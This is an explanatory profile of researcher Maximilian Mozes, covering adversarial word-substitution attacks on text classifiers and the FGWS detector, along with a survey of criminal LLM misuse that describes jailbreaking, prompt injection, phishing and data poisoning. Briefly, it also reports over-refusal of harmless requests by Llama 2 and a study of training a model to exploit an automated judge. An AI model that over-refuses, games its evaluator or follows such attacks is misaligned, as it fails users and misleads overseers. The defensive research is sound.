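# Maximilian Mozes, from adversarial text research at University College London to Cohere

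## Mozes's education, research posts and collaborators

Maximilian Mozes is a computer scientist who studies how language-processing systems fail, how people can misuse them and what the systems draw on when they reason. He studied in Munich, completed a doctorate at University College London (UCL) in 2024 and went on to work at Cohere, a company that builds large language models. His publications span 2017 to 2025. Over those years the field moved from small models built for a single task to very large general ones. Mozes first analysed the small models, then fooled them, and later studied the large ones at Cohere.

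A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although its meaning for a human reader should not have changed. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which lets it write text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict general text. Post-training is the later training that makes it follow instructions, reason or behave as its developers want.

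Mozes has done nearly all his work with other people. He is first author of nine of the 25 works listed on his homepage, all nine dated between 2021 and 2023. Other people led the rest, except for one credited to a whole company.

### Munich, Amsterdam and the first papers

Mozes received a bachelor's degree in computer science, with a minor in mathematics, from the Technical University of Munich in March 2019. According to his homepage, he had by then been a visiting scholar in the Language and Information Technologies group at the University of Michigan and a research intern in the psychology department of the University of Amsterdam. He gives no dates for either position. The Amsterdam internship probably mattered more, judging by the names on his early papers.

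Bennett Kleinberg, who later became one of Mozes's two doctoral supervisors, appears on 16 of the 25 entries. He was then working on lie detection. The University of Amsterdam's *B.A.R. Kleinberg, 1988* records his January 2019 doctorate in psychology, for a thesis on detecting deceptive intentions on a large scale, supervised by Arnoud Arntz and Bruno Verschuere. Arntz and Verschuere also joined Kleinberg and Mozes on a 2018 article in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* about detecting deception automatically from named entities, the specific people, places, organisations and dates that a text mentions. Software can identify these fairly well.

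Researchers can also use the same technique to remove names and places from a document. In 2017, while Mozes was an undergraduate, he and Kleinberg published NETANOS (Named Entity-based Text Anonymization for Open Science), a tool that finds such details so that researchers can share texts without exposing the people in them. NETANOS relied on an existing entity tagger from Stanford, which spared its makers from annotating training data but limited the tool to persons, locations, organisations and dates.

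Other early papers measured sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. The ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics papers, lists under Mozes's name a 2018 study of 27,333 video blogs, led by Kleinberg. It tracked the tone of each video from beginning to end and sorted the resulting curves into seven shapes, the most common of which was a build-up towards a positive ending. A 2019 study led by Felix Soldner applied the method to eight left- and right-leaning news channels on YouTube. Two of the seven patterns it found differed in frequency with political leaning, but the patterns had no clear relation to a video's popularity. These studies did not concern attacks on models, but they made Mozes familiar with sentiment before he set out to fool sentiment classifiers.

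### A doctorate in a crime-science setting

Mozes took his doctorate in computer science at UCL under Lewis Griffin and Kleinberg, who by then held posts at both Tilburg University and UCL. Two biographies from his last years as a student list both supervisors, one on the conference platform Underline's *Maximilian Mozes* page and the other accompanying his September 2023 interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, *LLMs for Evil*. Underline describes his research as measuring and improving the robustness of language-processing models. Data Skeptic adds the safety and security of large language models.

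The setting of Mozes's doctorate was unusual for a computer scientist. Its first paper, *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges the support of the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, a UCL centre that tries to anticipate offences before they become common. The centre's director, the criminologist Shane Johnson, is particularly interested in how technological change creates new opportunities for offending, according to EIPA's *Shane Johnson*. In an early look at artificial intelligence, the centre brought together experts from universities, companies, the police, government and the security agencies to rank 20 crimes that AI might make possible, according to Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime*. Fake audio and video ranked highest. Griffin was the lead investigator.

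Research on misclassified film reviews is relevant to the crime research centre that funded it because platforms use text classifiers to filter what people post, and people who want to get past the filter have a reason to reword their posts. In a 2020 paper on threatening language, discussed below, Mozes and his colleagues had noted that some fringe communities may keep changing their vocabulary to escape automatic moderation. A word-level adversarial example is a systematic version of the same tactic. Mozes also spoke regularly to students of crime science, in Amsterdam in May 2019 on the vulnerabilities of emerging AI technologies and at UCL from December 2019 on the robustness of intelligent systems.

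During Mozes's doctorate, Pontus Stenetorp, also at UCL, worked with him on the first two papers about adversarial examples. Max Bartolo joined for the second, in 2021, and was later one of Mozes's co-authors at Cohere.

### Threatening language and anonymous text

The forensic work continued alongside the doctorate, and people outside the group have used some of it. *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020) presents a word list for threat assessment, which involves judging whether someone who writes a threatening message is likely to act on it. Isabelle van der Vegt led the construction of the list. Psychologists had long used general-purpose dictionaries to measure things like the share of angry or anxious words in a text. Those dictionaries had no categories for many of the things that threat assessors look for, and developers of the more specialised ones often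 did not disclose how they had chosen the words.

The team therefore started by asking 21 assessors, who had 16 years of experience on average, what they would look for in a threatening text. Van der Vegt sorted the answers into 79 categories and kept the 22 that a word list could feasibly capture, including weaponry, desperation, fixation, planning and loneliness. Thirteen doctoral students then wrote down words for each category, 1,951 in all. Software expanded the list to 24,322 candidates by adding related words from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and the ten nearest neighbours of each word in a vector space, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. Finally, 2,318 people recruited online rated how well each word fitted its category from 0 to 10. After removing careless ratings and unfamiliar words, and merging words with the same stem, the team had 20,502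 entries.

The team ran most of its own tests with a stricter version, which included only the 3,643 words that scored 7 or higher on average. A program counts how often the words in a category occur and divides by the length of the text. Texts by violent and non-violent authors differed clearly in several categories. Telling individual texts apart was harder, and van der Vegt and colleagues call the classification results promising but in need of improvement. That caution seems right, because a word count doesn't show who is threatening whom or whether the writer is only reporting a threat, and a false alarm in police work can do someone real harm. Outsiders can at least use the published word lists to check why a text scored as it did.

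Other researchers have since used the dictionary to study radical misogynist forums, the language of the American news channels Fox and MSNBC, and verbal aggression in the German parliament. They had to translate the German speeches into English first. *Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (2025) addresses this need for translation with Dutch, German and Italian versions.

Mozes also worked on a successor to the anonymisation tool NETANOS, with a grant that he and his colleagues won from the publisher SAGE in 2019. Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) presented and evaluated the new tool in *Textwash*. It was meant for texts such as police reports, interviews and health records, which researchers cannot share as they stand. Blacking out every sensitive word would leave text that nobody can analyse, so Textwash replaces each sensitive phrase with a numbered label for its type. "London" becomes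 "LOCATION_1" wherever it occurs in the document, so a reader or a program can still follow the sentence and see that two passages refer to the same place. The tool runs offline on an ordinary laptop, so it can be used when the law forbids sending the data to anybody else.

Textwash finds the phrases with BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, which the team trained further on 3,717 documents: 1,800 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, 1,500 Wikipedia articles about people and 417 texts from the British National Corpus. Two experts had marked every sensitive phrase in these documents. Besides categories such as names, addresses and occupations, they used one for identifying details that fit nowhere else. This category is the main conceptual step beyond NETANOS. A mention of a peculiar pronunciation error, or of an actor's part in the last film of a famous series, may be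 enough to identify someone without naming them. *Man vs the machine*, a 2023 paper on anonymisation in the age of large language models, also highlights this catch-all category in its description of Textwash.

*No Intruder, no Validity*, a 2021 paper by Mozes (first author) and Kleinberg, proposed three tests for such a tool: how accurately it finds sensitive phrases, how much useful information the text loses, and whether a motivated intruder can still identify the person. Most earlier tools had passed only the first. On the second, Kleinberg and colleagues report that Textwash loses a negligible 0.84% of information. For the third, they collected descriptions of very famous, semi-famous and invented people, ran them through the tool and asked human participants to name the person. In the realistic use cases, participants succeeded between 1.01% and 2.01% of the time, and a second study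 gave similar results. These figures are for human intruders in 2022. A large language model can recall far more about far more people than a paid participant can, so the same texts may be less safe today than the percentages suggest.

In 2020 Kleinberg, van der Vegt and Mozes collected 5,000 short and long texts in which people described their feelings about COVID-19. The participants also rated those feelings directly, and the ratings let researchers check automatic emotion measurements. Mozes led the follow-up a year later, published in *Scientific Reports*.

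### Internships and Cohere

During his doctorate, Mozes did two industry internships. At Spotify Research, he worked on moderating podcast content. He then joined the PAIR (People + AI Research) team at Google Research, where he used large language models to measure the safety of dialogue. His homepage gives no dates for either internship, but he published two papers with Google co-authors in 2023, including one on building safety classifiers from very few examples. That year he also led a survey of how criminals might use language models. From 2022 to 2024, he helped organise an annual workshop on representation learning, the study of how models encode language internally.

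Mozes's next employer was Cohere, which former Google researchers founded in 2019, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. The company sells language models mainly to businesses and has offices in cities including Toronto, San Francisco and London. A March 2026 copy of Mozes's homepage lists him as a Senior Research Scientist but gives no start date. He most likely joined between September 2023, when he was still a doctoral student, and April 2025, when his name appeared on a Cohere report.

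That report, Cohere's *Command A* (2025), describes a model with 111 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cohere designed it for office work in 23 languages, such as answering questions from a company's own documents, and made it small enough to run on two high-end graphics processors. Cohere also released the model's weights for non-commercial research.

The report shows how much post-training can involve. Cohere first taught the pretrained model to follow instructions. It then made six copies, trained each as a specialist in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents or answering from retrieved sources, and merged them back into one model by combining their parameters. Cohere then trained a second round of six specialists, this time with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The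 score can come from checking the answer in mathematics and code, while for safety it came from comparisons between pairs of responses. After merging these specialists, Cohere refined the model's style until human raters stopped preferring each new version to the last.

There is no evidence that Mozes worked on the safety specialist model or the merging, though his background might suggest either. He had experience with safety classifiers and had co-written a 2024 paper, led by Ansh Arora, on merging models to remove planted behaviour. *Command A* lists more than two hundred people alphabetically under "Team Cohere" without assigning roles, and his homepage describes no part in post-training. His job title does not show what he worked on either, because the company uses it for quite different jobs. Cohere (2025) advertised for a Senior Research Scientist in its research arm, Cohere Labs,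 while Cohere's *Senior Research Scientist, Model Evaluation* offers the same rank to someone who would design benchmarks.

His papers from this period are better evidence of what he has worked on, though not of his role at Cohere. Apart from the company report, three of his papers appeared in 2025, all with Bartolo as a co-author. Laura Ruis led the one that examines which pretraining documents a model draws on when it reasons. Lisa Alazraki led the other two, one on learning from wrong answers and one on training a model to exploit an automated judge's preferences.

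## Word substitutions that fool text classifiers

A word-level attack replaces single words in a text until a classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker usually doesn't need to see inside the model, only to submit a text and read the label and the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to that label. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) divides the procedure into two steps, finding a position where a change would affect the prediction and then finding the replacement that harms the prediction most.

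TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), removes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the model gives a review a 95% probability of being positive with the word "superb" and 60% without it, "superb" gets an importance score of 0.35. TextFooler then tries replacing words with others nearby in a vector space, starting with the most important word and stopping when the label changes.

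Other attacks differ mainly in where they find substitutes and how they search. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet and prioritizes those that lower the model's confidence most. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and improves them over many generations. BAE removes a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, while SememePSO looks for substitutes that share sememes, the smallest units of meaning, with the original word.

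### What makes an attack valid

The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice. In text, a reader can see every changed word, so the attacker has to preserve the meaning and make the altered text read naturally.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, turned this into four constraints and illustrated them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Scrambling the letters reduces the overlap with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. People who download an illegal PDF, for example, may not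 care that someone has visibly altered it.

Jin and colleagues described TextFooler as preserving both meaning and grammar. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The genetic attack scored 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, a reasonable label for the new wording. The team then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, which reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

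A high attack success rate may therefore reflect lax rules more than a fragile model. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the substitution attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text. They concluded that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature suggests.

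### Detecting attacks by word frequency

In his first paper on the subject, a 2020 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2021, Mozes and three colleagues looked for what adversarial substitutions have in common. They attacked film review classifiers, the strongest of which was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They tested the attacks on 1,821 single sentences from the SST-2 dataset and 2,000 full reviews from IMDb. Besides PWWS and the genetic attack, they used two simple baselines. The random baseline swaps random words for random synonyms, while the prioritised baseline chooses the most damaging synonym for each word.

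In every comparison, the substitutes were rarer in the classifier's training data than the words they replaced. For the PWWS attack on IMDb, the average gap was 2.5 on a natural-log scale, so a typical substitute was about twelve times rarer than the original. The effect size (Cohen's d, the gap divided by the spread of the values) was 1.0, and anything above 0.8 counts as large.

The random baseline produced an even wider gap, with an effect size of 1.6, so the attacks probably don't select for rare words. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so almost any swap from a thesaurus will make a text more unusual. On SST-2, much of the gap came from substitutes that never occurred in the training data. Without them, the effect size for both PWWS and the genetic attack drops to 0.4.

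The detector that Mozes and colleagues built on this pattern, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), tries to reverse the swap:

1. Count how often each word of the text X occurs in the classifier's training data, and take the logarithm. Mark every word that falls below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect near-synonyms from WordNet and from a vector space. Insert the most frequent one if it is more common than the marked word. The result is a new text, X′.
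3. Let y be the label that the classifier gave X, and f(X)ᵧ its confidence in that label. Flag X as adversarial if f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ, where γ is a second threshold.

A normal text should keep its label after this rewording, but an adversarial text's label depends on a few unusual words and tends to change when they are replaced. The team chose δ using examples from the prioritised baseline, and set γ so that the method would flag at most 10% of normal texts in a validation set as adversarial. The method does not require retraining the classifier.

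One of the paper's examples is the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classifies as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaces "smart sweet" with "impertinent odoriferous", and the label changes to negative at 56.3%. Both new words are rare, so FGWS replaces them with more common neighbours, which happen to be "smart" and "sweet". The classifier returns to positive at 99.9%, and its confidence in "negative" drops from 0.563 to 0.001. FGWS flags the sentence as adversarial if this drop of about 0.56 is greater than γ. The attack is also invalid, since no reader would take "odoriferous" as a synonym for "sweet" here.

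The main competing method was DISP, which uses two BERT-based networks, one to spot altered words and one to reconstruct the originals. The table gives F1 scores for detecting attacks on RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | Attack | DISP | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random baseline | 73.6 | 86.6 |
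| IMDb | Prioritised baseline | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | Random baseline | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised baseline | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 69.6 | 74.2 |

The lead of up to 13 points for FGWS over DISP in the paper's abstract comes from the random baseline on IMDb, an attack so weak that RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the altered reviews correctly. PWWS cut RoBERTa's accuracy to 41.0%. Against the genetic attack and PWWS, the lead on IMDb is about 7 points. On SST-2, FGWS ties with DISP once and loses once. These results are still respectable, since FGWS uses word counts and a thesaurus while DISP uses two trained neural networks.

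False alarms are a bigger problem than the F1 scores suggest, because the tests used equal numbers of normal and attacked texts. If ten in every thousand reviews were PWWS attacks, FGWS would catch about eight of them and raise about 92 false alarms at the rates measured on IMDb. A stricter γ reduces false alarms, but FGWS then misses more attacks. With false alarms held to 1% or 5%, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDb, depending on the attack and the setting.

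The appendix shows how FGWS makes individual errors. In a glowing review of a concert DVD, it replaced the rare word "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", which is close to it in the vector space. This and other bad swaps changed the review's predicted label, even though no attack had altered the text. In another case, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". The frequency of "ancient" was above δ, so FGWS changed nothing and missed the attack.

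The missed attack suggests that an attacker might evade FGWS by using only substitutes as common as the original words. In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made attacks much weaker because it left fewer candidate words. They left a full test to future work. FGWS detects only word-level attacks, while DISP can also detect misspellings and other character-level changes.

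### How FGWS fared in later tests

Other groups soon began comparing their detectors with FGWS. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, called it the state of the art. Their detector, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal representation of a text, scored higher on four of five datasets, including IMDb (0.91 against 0.87). However, it must be trained on adversarial examples, while FGWS needs them only to set a threshold.

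A benchmark in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly when FGWS works. It measures AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. For BERT on IMDb, FGWS scored 90.8% against PWWS, 87.1% against TextFooler, and 78.4% against the stricter version of TextFooler from Morris and colleagues. On news headlines, it scored 84.2% against the original TextFooler and 71.9% against the stricter version. FGWS is therefore weaker against attacks that better preserve meaning, which should concern defenders most.

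By 2025 newer detectors mostly outperformed FGWS. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides words one at a time, lets a language model fill the gaps and checks whether the label changes. It had a higher F1 score than FGWS in 15 of 16 comparisons on news text and film reviews.

There is less evidence about attackers who know which detector they face. Yoo and colleagues simulated such attackers, as did Raina and Gales, but each team targeted its own detector. FGWS improved by 0.8 to 2.5 points under the attack from Yoo and colleagues, which pushes a text further towards the wrong label. An attacker trying to beat FGWS would instead avoid rare words, which neither paper tested.

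### People against algorithms

If strict rules make most automated attacks fail, valid word-level attacks may be almost impossible. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) examined this by asking people to create the attacks. People know what a sentence means and whether it sounds natural, so they might find valid attacks where algorithms break the rules.

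Mozes and his colleagues recruited 43 crowdworkers and gave them four increasingly difficult tasks against a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. When workers could write a misleading review from scratch, they fooled the model 80% of the time. When they could replace any word in an existing review with any other, they succeeded 86% of the time. In the final task, they also had to preserve meaning and grammar, and their success rate fell to 48.8% of 170 reviews. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

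During the final task, workers saw the model's new prediction after every change. The interface also coloured each word by its saliency, which is how much the model's confidence changes when a meaningless token replaces the word. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the resulting texts, and the team ran four algorithms on the same reviews. The query counts below cover only successful attacks that kept the original sentiment.

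| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Average queries | Texts with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews for which each method produced a successful attack that kept the sentiment, about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. These figures are approximate because the team excluded 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral. The successful human attacks did not differ significantly from the automated ones in naturalness, but this is weak evidence that they were equally natural because there were fewer than 50 human examples to compare.

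TextFooler's 93% measures how often it preserves sentiment, which is much easier than preserving meaning, so the figure is consistent with the finding that it often changes the meaning. A long review can contain a few contradictory words without changing its overall verdict. In a review that called a film one of the "dullest" the reviewer had ever seen, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which reverses the meaning of the phrase. Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score because the rest of it was scathing.

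Mozes and colleagues report that people needed 10.9 queries on average, while the algorithms needed hundreds or, in the case of SememePSO, more than 100,000. But the human count excludes the queries used to compute saliency for the coloured hints, about one per word. The median IMDb review in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues has 161 words, so including those queries would bring the human total to around 170, closer to BAE's 293.

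The paper acknowledges that the comparison is also uneven in the number of attempts. Nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts on one review, and the team did not test how the algorithms would do with only a dozen or so. People took a long time even with few queries, averaging 111 minutes on the four reviews in the final task, or nearly half an hour per review.

### How people choose their words

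A year later, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) examined the workers' strategies in the same data, using only the examples that preserved sentiment.

The clearest difference was in word frequency. People also tended to choose rarer words, but the effect size was only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the genetic attack and BAE and 0.8 for TextFooler and SememePSO. People swapped "makers" for "producers", while TextFooler at one point replaced "like" with the non-word "iove". FGWS looks for rare words, so it will probably have more trouble with a person who rewords a post by hand than with the algorithms its makers tested it on, although the paper does not test it on the human examples.

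People also stayed closer to the original word than three of the four attacks did. Their substitutions had an average distance of 0.47 in the vector space, where 0 means that two words point in the same direction. The genetic attack averaged 0.44, and the other three ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. But words that are close in this space can still differ in meaning, and some workers wrote the opposite of the original word, replacing "best" with "worst" or "love" with "hate".

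The evidence that people target emotional words is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Of the words people replaced, 22.9% carried positive or negative sentiment, compared with 21.8% for SememePSO and 16.5% for BAE, and only the difference from BAE was statistically significant. The differences were larger among the substitutes people chose, 20.7% of which carried sentiment, compared with about 14% for TextFooler and the genetic attack and 4.3% for BAE.

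It is less clear how much the coloured hints helped. Workers showed almost no tendency to replace salient words first (a correlation of −0.05), though attacks were somewhat more likely to succeed when the replaced words were more salient on average (0.26). Workers preferred to change words at the beginning and end of a review, perhaps because readers pay most attention there, but changes in the middle affected the model's confidence about as much. Substitutions had little effect after about the sixth round, though the task required at least 15.

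These findings all come from 170 film reviews and 43 people, and the researchers knew little about those people's language skills. Mozes and colleagues suggest repeating the study with more formal writing, such as journalism, where good substitutes may be harder to find.

### Word-level attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates a defence with TextFooler and PWWS, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler to several language models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) studies word-level attacks generated by evolutionary search.

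Validity also remains a problem. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the sentence's meaning, and avoids this problem by altering characters instead of words. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) holds that a robustness test has to consider meaning and fluency as well as changed labels.

In principle, a word-level attack also works on an LLM prompted to act as a classifier, since it still takes in words and returns a label. However, both the attacker and the defender may have less information. If the LLM returns a label without a confidence score, the attacker cannot rank words by importance as TextFooler does and has much less to guide the search. FGWS also needs confidence scores, along with word counts from the training data, and a company that rents access to somebody else's model may have neither. The company could count words in a public collection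 of texts instead, but a word that is rare there may appear many thousands of times in the LLM's training data.

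## Criminal misuse of language models and defences against it

A language model can do harm while working exactly as its developers intended, because a criminal may want the text it writes. The attacks in the previous section instead depend on a model giving the wrong label. In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the research on this problem. Mozes wrote it with his two supervisors, Kleinberg and Griffin, and Xuanli He, also at UCL. He discussed it in an interview that Data Skeptic (2023) released on 25 September. Mozes also lists two invited talks on it, at Nokia Bell Labs in January 2024 and at Tilburg University in November 2024.

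### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

Mozes and colleagues sort the research into three categories. A threat is a harmful use that a model's abilities make possible, such as writing fraudulent emails. A prevention measure is anything developers do to stop such uses. A vulnerability is a flaw left by imperfect prevention, and anyone who exploits it brings back the original threat.

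The threats include fraud, malware and misinformation. Two criminal tools, WormGPT and FraudGPT, had appeared a month before the survey, and WormGPT was built on a freely available model. On misinformation, Mozes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kreps and colleagues used versions of GPT-2 to write 20 news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Most readers found the stories credible, and only those from the smallest version scored significantly below a real *New York Times* article. The researchers had picked the best stories by hand, but the larger versions also scored higher than the smallest in a follow-up without this selection.

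Other threats in the survey are data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and memorisation, which can let people extract private details from the model. Both fit the definition less well than fraud does, because they are weaknesses of the model rather than uses of its writing.

Red teaming is one of the prevention measures. People deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can find the failures. In one study that Mozes and colleagues describe, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 such attempts. Filtering relies on a safety classifier, which flags text that a given policy forbids. Developers can also train the model on human feedback, using people's choices between pairs of answers.

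All of these defences have drawbacks or gaps. In one test of 200 harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a question about making someone "explode with laughter", Llama 2 refused almost 40% outright and GPT-4 refused 6%. OpenAI's detector of machine-written text scored an AUC of 0.97 on familiar kinds of text but 0.66 on a harder set, and other researchers found that such detectors often misclassify the work of non-native English writers as machine-written.

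The main vulnerabilities are jailbreaking and prompt injection. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model produces what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is an attempt to reveal or override the developer's instructions to the model.

Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into opening a harmful attachment or giving away a password. Hazell demonstrated that OpenAI's models could use Wikipedia articles to write personalised phishing emails to 600 British members of parliament. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails in about two hours for $10. Mozes and colleagues point out that he did not measure how good the emails were.

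Developers try to prevent criminal misuse by training models to refuse and by filtering their output. Kang and colleagues nevertheless got past OpenAI's filters in most of the scenarios they tried, including phishing. They also had people rate scam emails from several models, and ChatGPT's received high scores for being convincing and personal. These results were better evidence of the threat than Hazell had offered.

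A high rating doesn't show that anyone would fall for the email. According to SuperDataScience's *LLMs Are Delighted to Help Phishing Scams*, a later Reuters investigation tested this more directly by trying chatbot-written phishing emails on senior volunteers in California, many of whom fell for the familiar or urgent wording.

### What the survey's authors argue

Mozes and colleagues also counted how many of the papers they considered relevant had passed peer review. Of these, 27 of 36 on threats had passed, compared with 20 of 42 on prevention measures and 3 of 15 on vulnerabilities. In total, 43 of the 93 papers had not. So few papers on vulnerabilities had passed probably because the subject was new and peer review takes months. The team chose papers from its own knowledge of the field instead of searching systematically, so the counts may not represent the literature as a whole. Mozes's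 homepage lists the survey as a preprint.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that peer review is critical for identifying the most pressing problems and deciding which to tackle first. They cite a related argument by Bender and Hanna in *Scientific American* that talk of existential threats distracts from the harm AI already does, and that regulators should rely on peer-reviewed work. Mozes and colleagues take no side on existential risk.

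Their count shows a difficulty with relying on peer review, since a developer who had waited for it in 2023 would have ignored most of the known vulnerabilities. A jailbreak works whether or not a reviewer has approved the paper about it. Review seems more useful for judging how serious a threat is than for deciding whether to fix a flaw that anyone can reproduce.

The survey also argues that the companies providing LLMs, and the people using them, must weigh usefulness against safety, as the refusals of harmless requests show. It reports two stronger theoretical arguments. Wolf and colleagues argue that a model remains open to attack unless its developers remove an unwanted behaviour completely, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that making large models more secure must substantially reduce their accuracy.

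Mozes and colleagues highlight two future concerns. Personalisation could let people tailor content to an individual's interests, and a flood of machine-written information could make people distrust digital media in general. They expect personalisation to make the second problem worse.

Part of their worry about propaganda was that models might respond to persuasion much as people do. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. Both groups rated a statement as truer if they had seen it before, by 0.26 points for the people and 0.54 for the simulated participants on a six-point scale. In a second experiment, on populist framing of news, GPT-3 reproduced some human reactions, including an unexpected drop in persuasion when an article blamed immigrants. It did not reproduce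 the stronger effect on willingness to act among people who felt deprived. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the first result holds for newer models, then tests several of them.

### Later evidence of misuse

Criminals have since done much of what the survey described. According to *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, published by Cisco's security research group, Talos, they jailbreak legitimate models, use uncensored ones and build their own. The abstract of Huiyuan Xie's University of Cambridge talk, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, describes existing safety training as insufficient and possibly counterproductive.

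Uncensored models don't fit the survey's loop well. Someone who runs one on their own computer has no safeguard to get past, so a commercial provider's filters and refusal training make no difference. Of the main prevention measures in the survey, only detection of machine-written text might still help, and its record was poor. Mozes and colleagues knew that WormGPT used an open model, but they did not mention this problem with their loop.

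A bigger omission is agents, systems in which a model can act through software tools as well as write text. Cisco Talos found that sellers of criminal models advertise connections to tools that send emails, scan websites for weaknesses and check stolen credit card numbers. The sellers may exaggerate, but the products they describe differ from those in most of the survey, where a model writes something and a person then uses it.

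The survey mentions CounterCloud, a project that ran a complete disinformation news platform without human intervention. It also covers research on hostile instructions in web pages that a model reads while answering a user's question. This problem has become more serious with agents, because an agent that follows such instructions can take harmful actions as well as give a bad answer.

### Safety classifiers from small datasets

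Mozes had worked on one of the prevention measures. Many websites filtered comments with Perspective API, whose toxicity classifier had been trained on hundreds of millions of human annotations. A small forum could not collect nearly that much data, so it had to accept a filter that enforced someone else's policy, even when that policy differed from its own.

During his Google internship, Mozes worked on a cheaper alternative. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, used prompt tuning, which adapts a model by training a few input vectors while its own weights stay fixed. A model normally turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Prompt tuning learns some of these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words:

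1. Take a pretrained LLM and freeze its weights. Put a short series of adjustable vectors P, ten in most of the experiments, in front of the text. They start out as the vectors of randomly chosen common tokens.
2. Give the model a text x with a known label y, such as "yes" for a hostile comment, and read off the probability it assigns to that label.
3. Calculate the loss, −log p(y | P, x), which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Adjust P slightly to reduce the loss.
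4. Repeat this for all the labelled examples, going through the whole set many times.
5. To classify a new text, put the finished P in front of it and compare the model's scores for the possible labels.

The larger of the two models in the study was Google's PaLM 62B, which has 62 billion parameters. Each of its vectors has 8,192 numbers, so ten vectors contain 81,920, roughly a millionth of the model's size. Many forums could therefore share one copy of the model, with each supplying only its own ten vectors.

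The team tested the method on seven datasets with 15 annotation schemes, each a separate classification task. Five datasets contain dialogue labelled as offensive or safe, although two are the same conversations cut to different lengths. A collection of newspaper comments has seven labels, including "sarcastic" and "condescending". The team wrote the last dataset, which has 150 answers to questions on controversial topics, with labels for whether each answer is neutral, covers several perspectives and explains the matter well.

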